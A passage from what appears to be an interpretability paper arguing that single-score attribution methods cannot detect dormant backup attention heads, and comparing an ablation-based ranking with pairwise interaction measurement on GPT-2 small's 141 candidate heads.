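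Researchers who search for circuits may reply that they need a single score per component to rank thousands of candidates before studying any interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues also use Shapley values or integrated gradients to shortlist features, then compute interactions only within the shortlist. Shortlisting this way is reasonable if every important component has some effect in the intact model.

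Dormant backups do not meet that condition. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated. So no score computed from these quantities can rank one above the other, whatever splitting rule it uses.

Gong and colleagues' ranking, described earlier, still gives each head one number, based on how its ablation effect changes when a chosen group is removed. That change equals the sum of all the head's interactions with the group, from pairs upwards. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the ranking took 283 runs. Measuring only the pair interactions would have taken 567 and separated the backups slightly less well, with a probability of 0.927 versus 0.941. The ranking depends on choosing the right group to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed three unrelated heads that caused similar damage,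 the probability fell to about 0.40, worse than chance.
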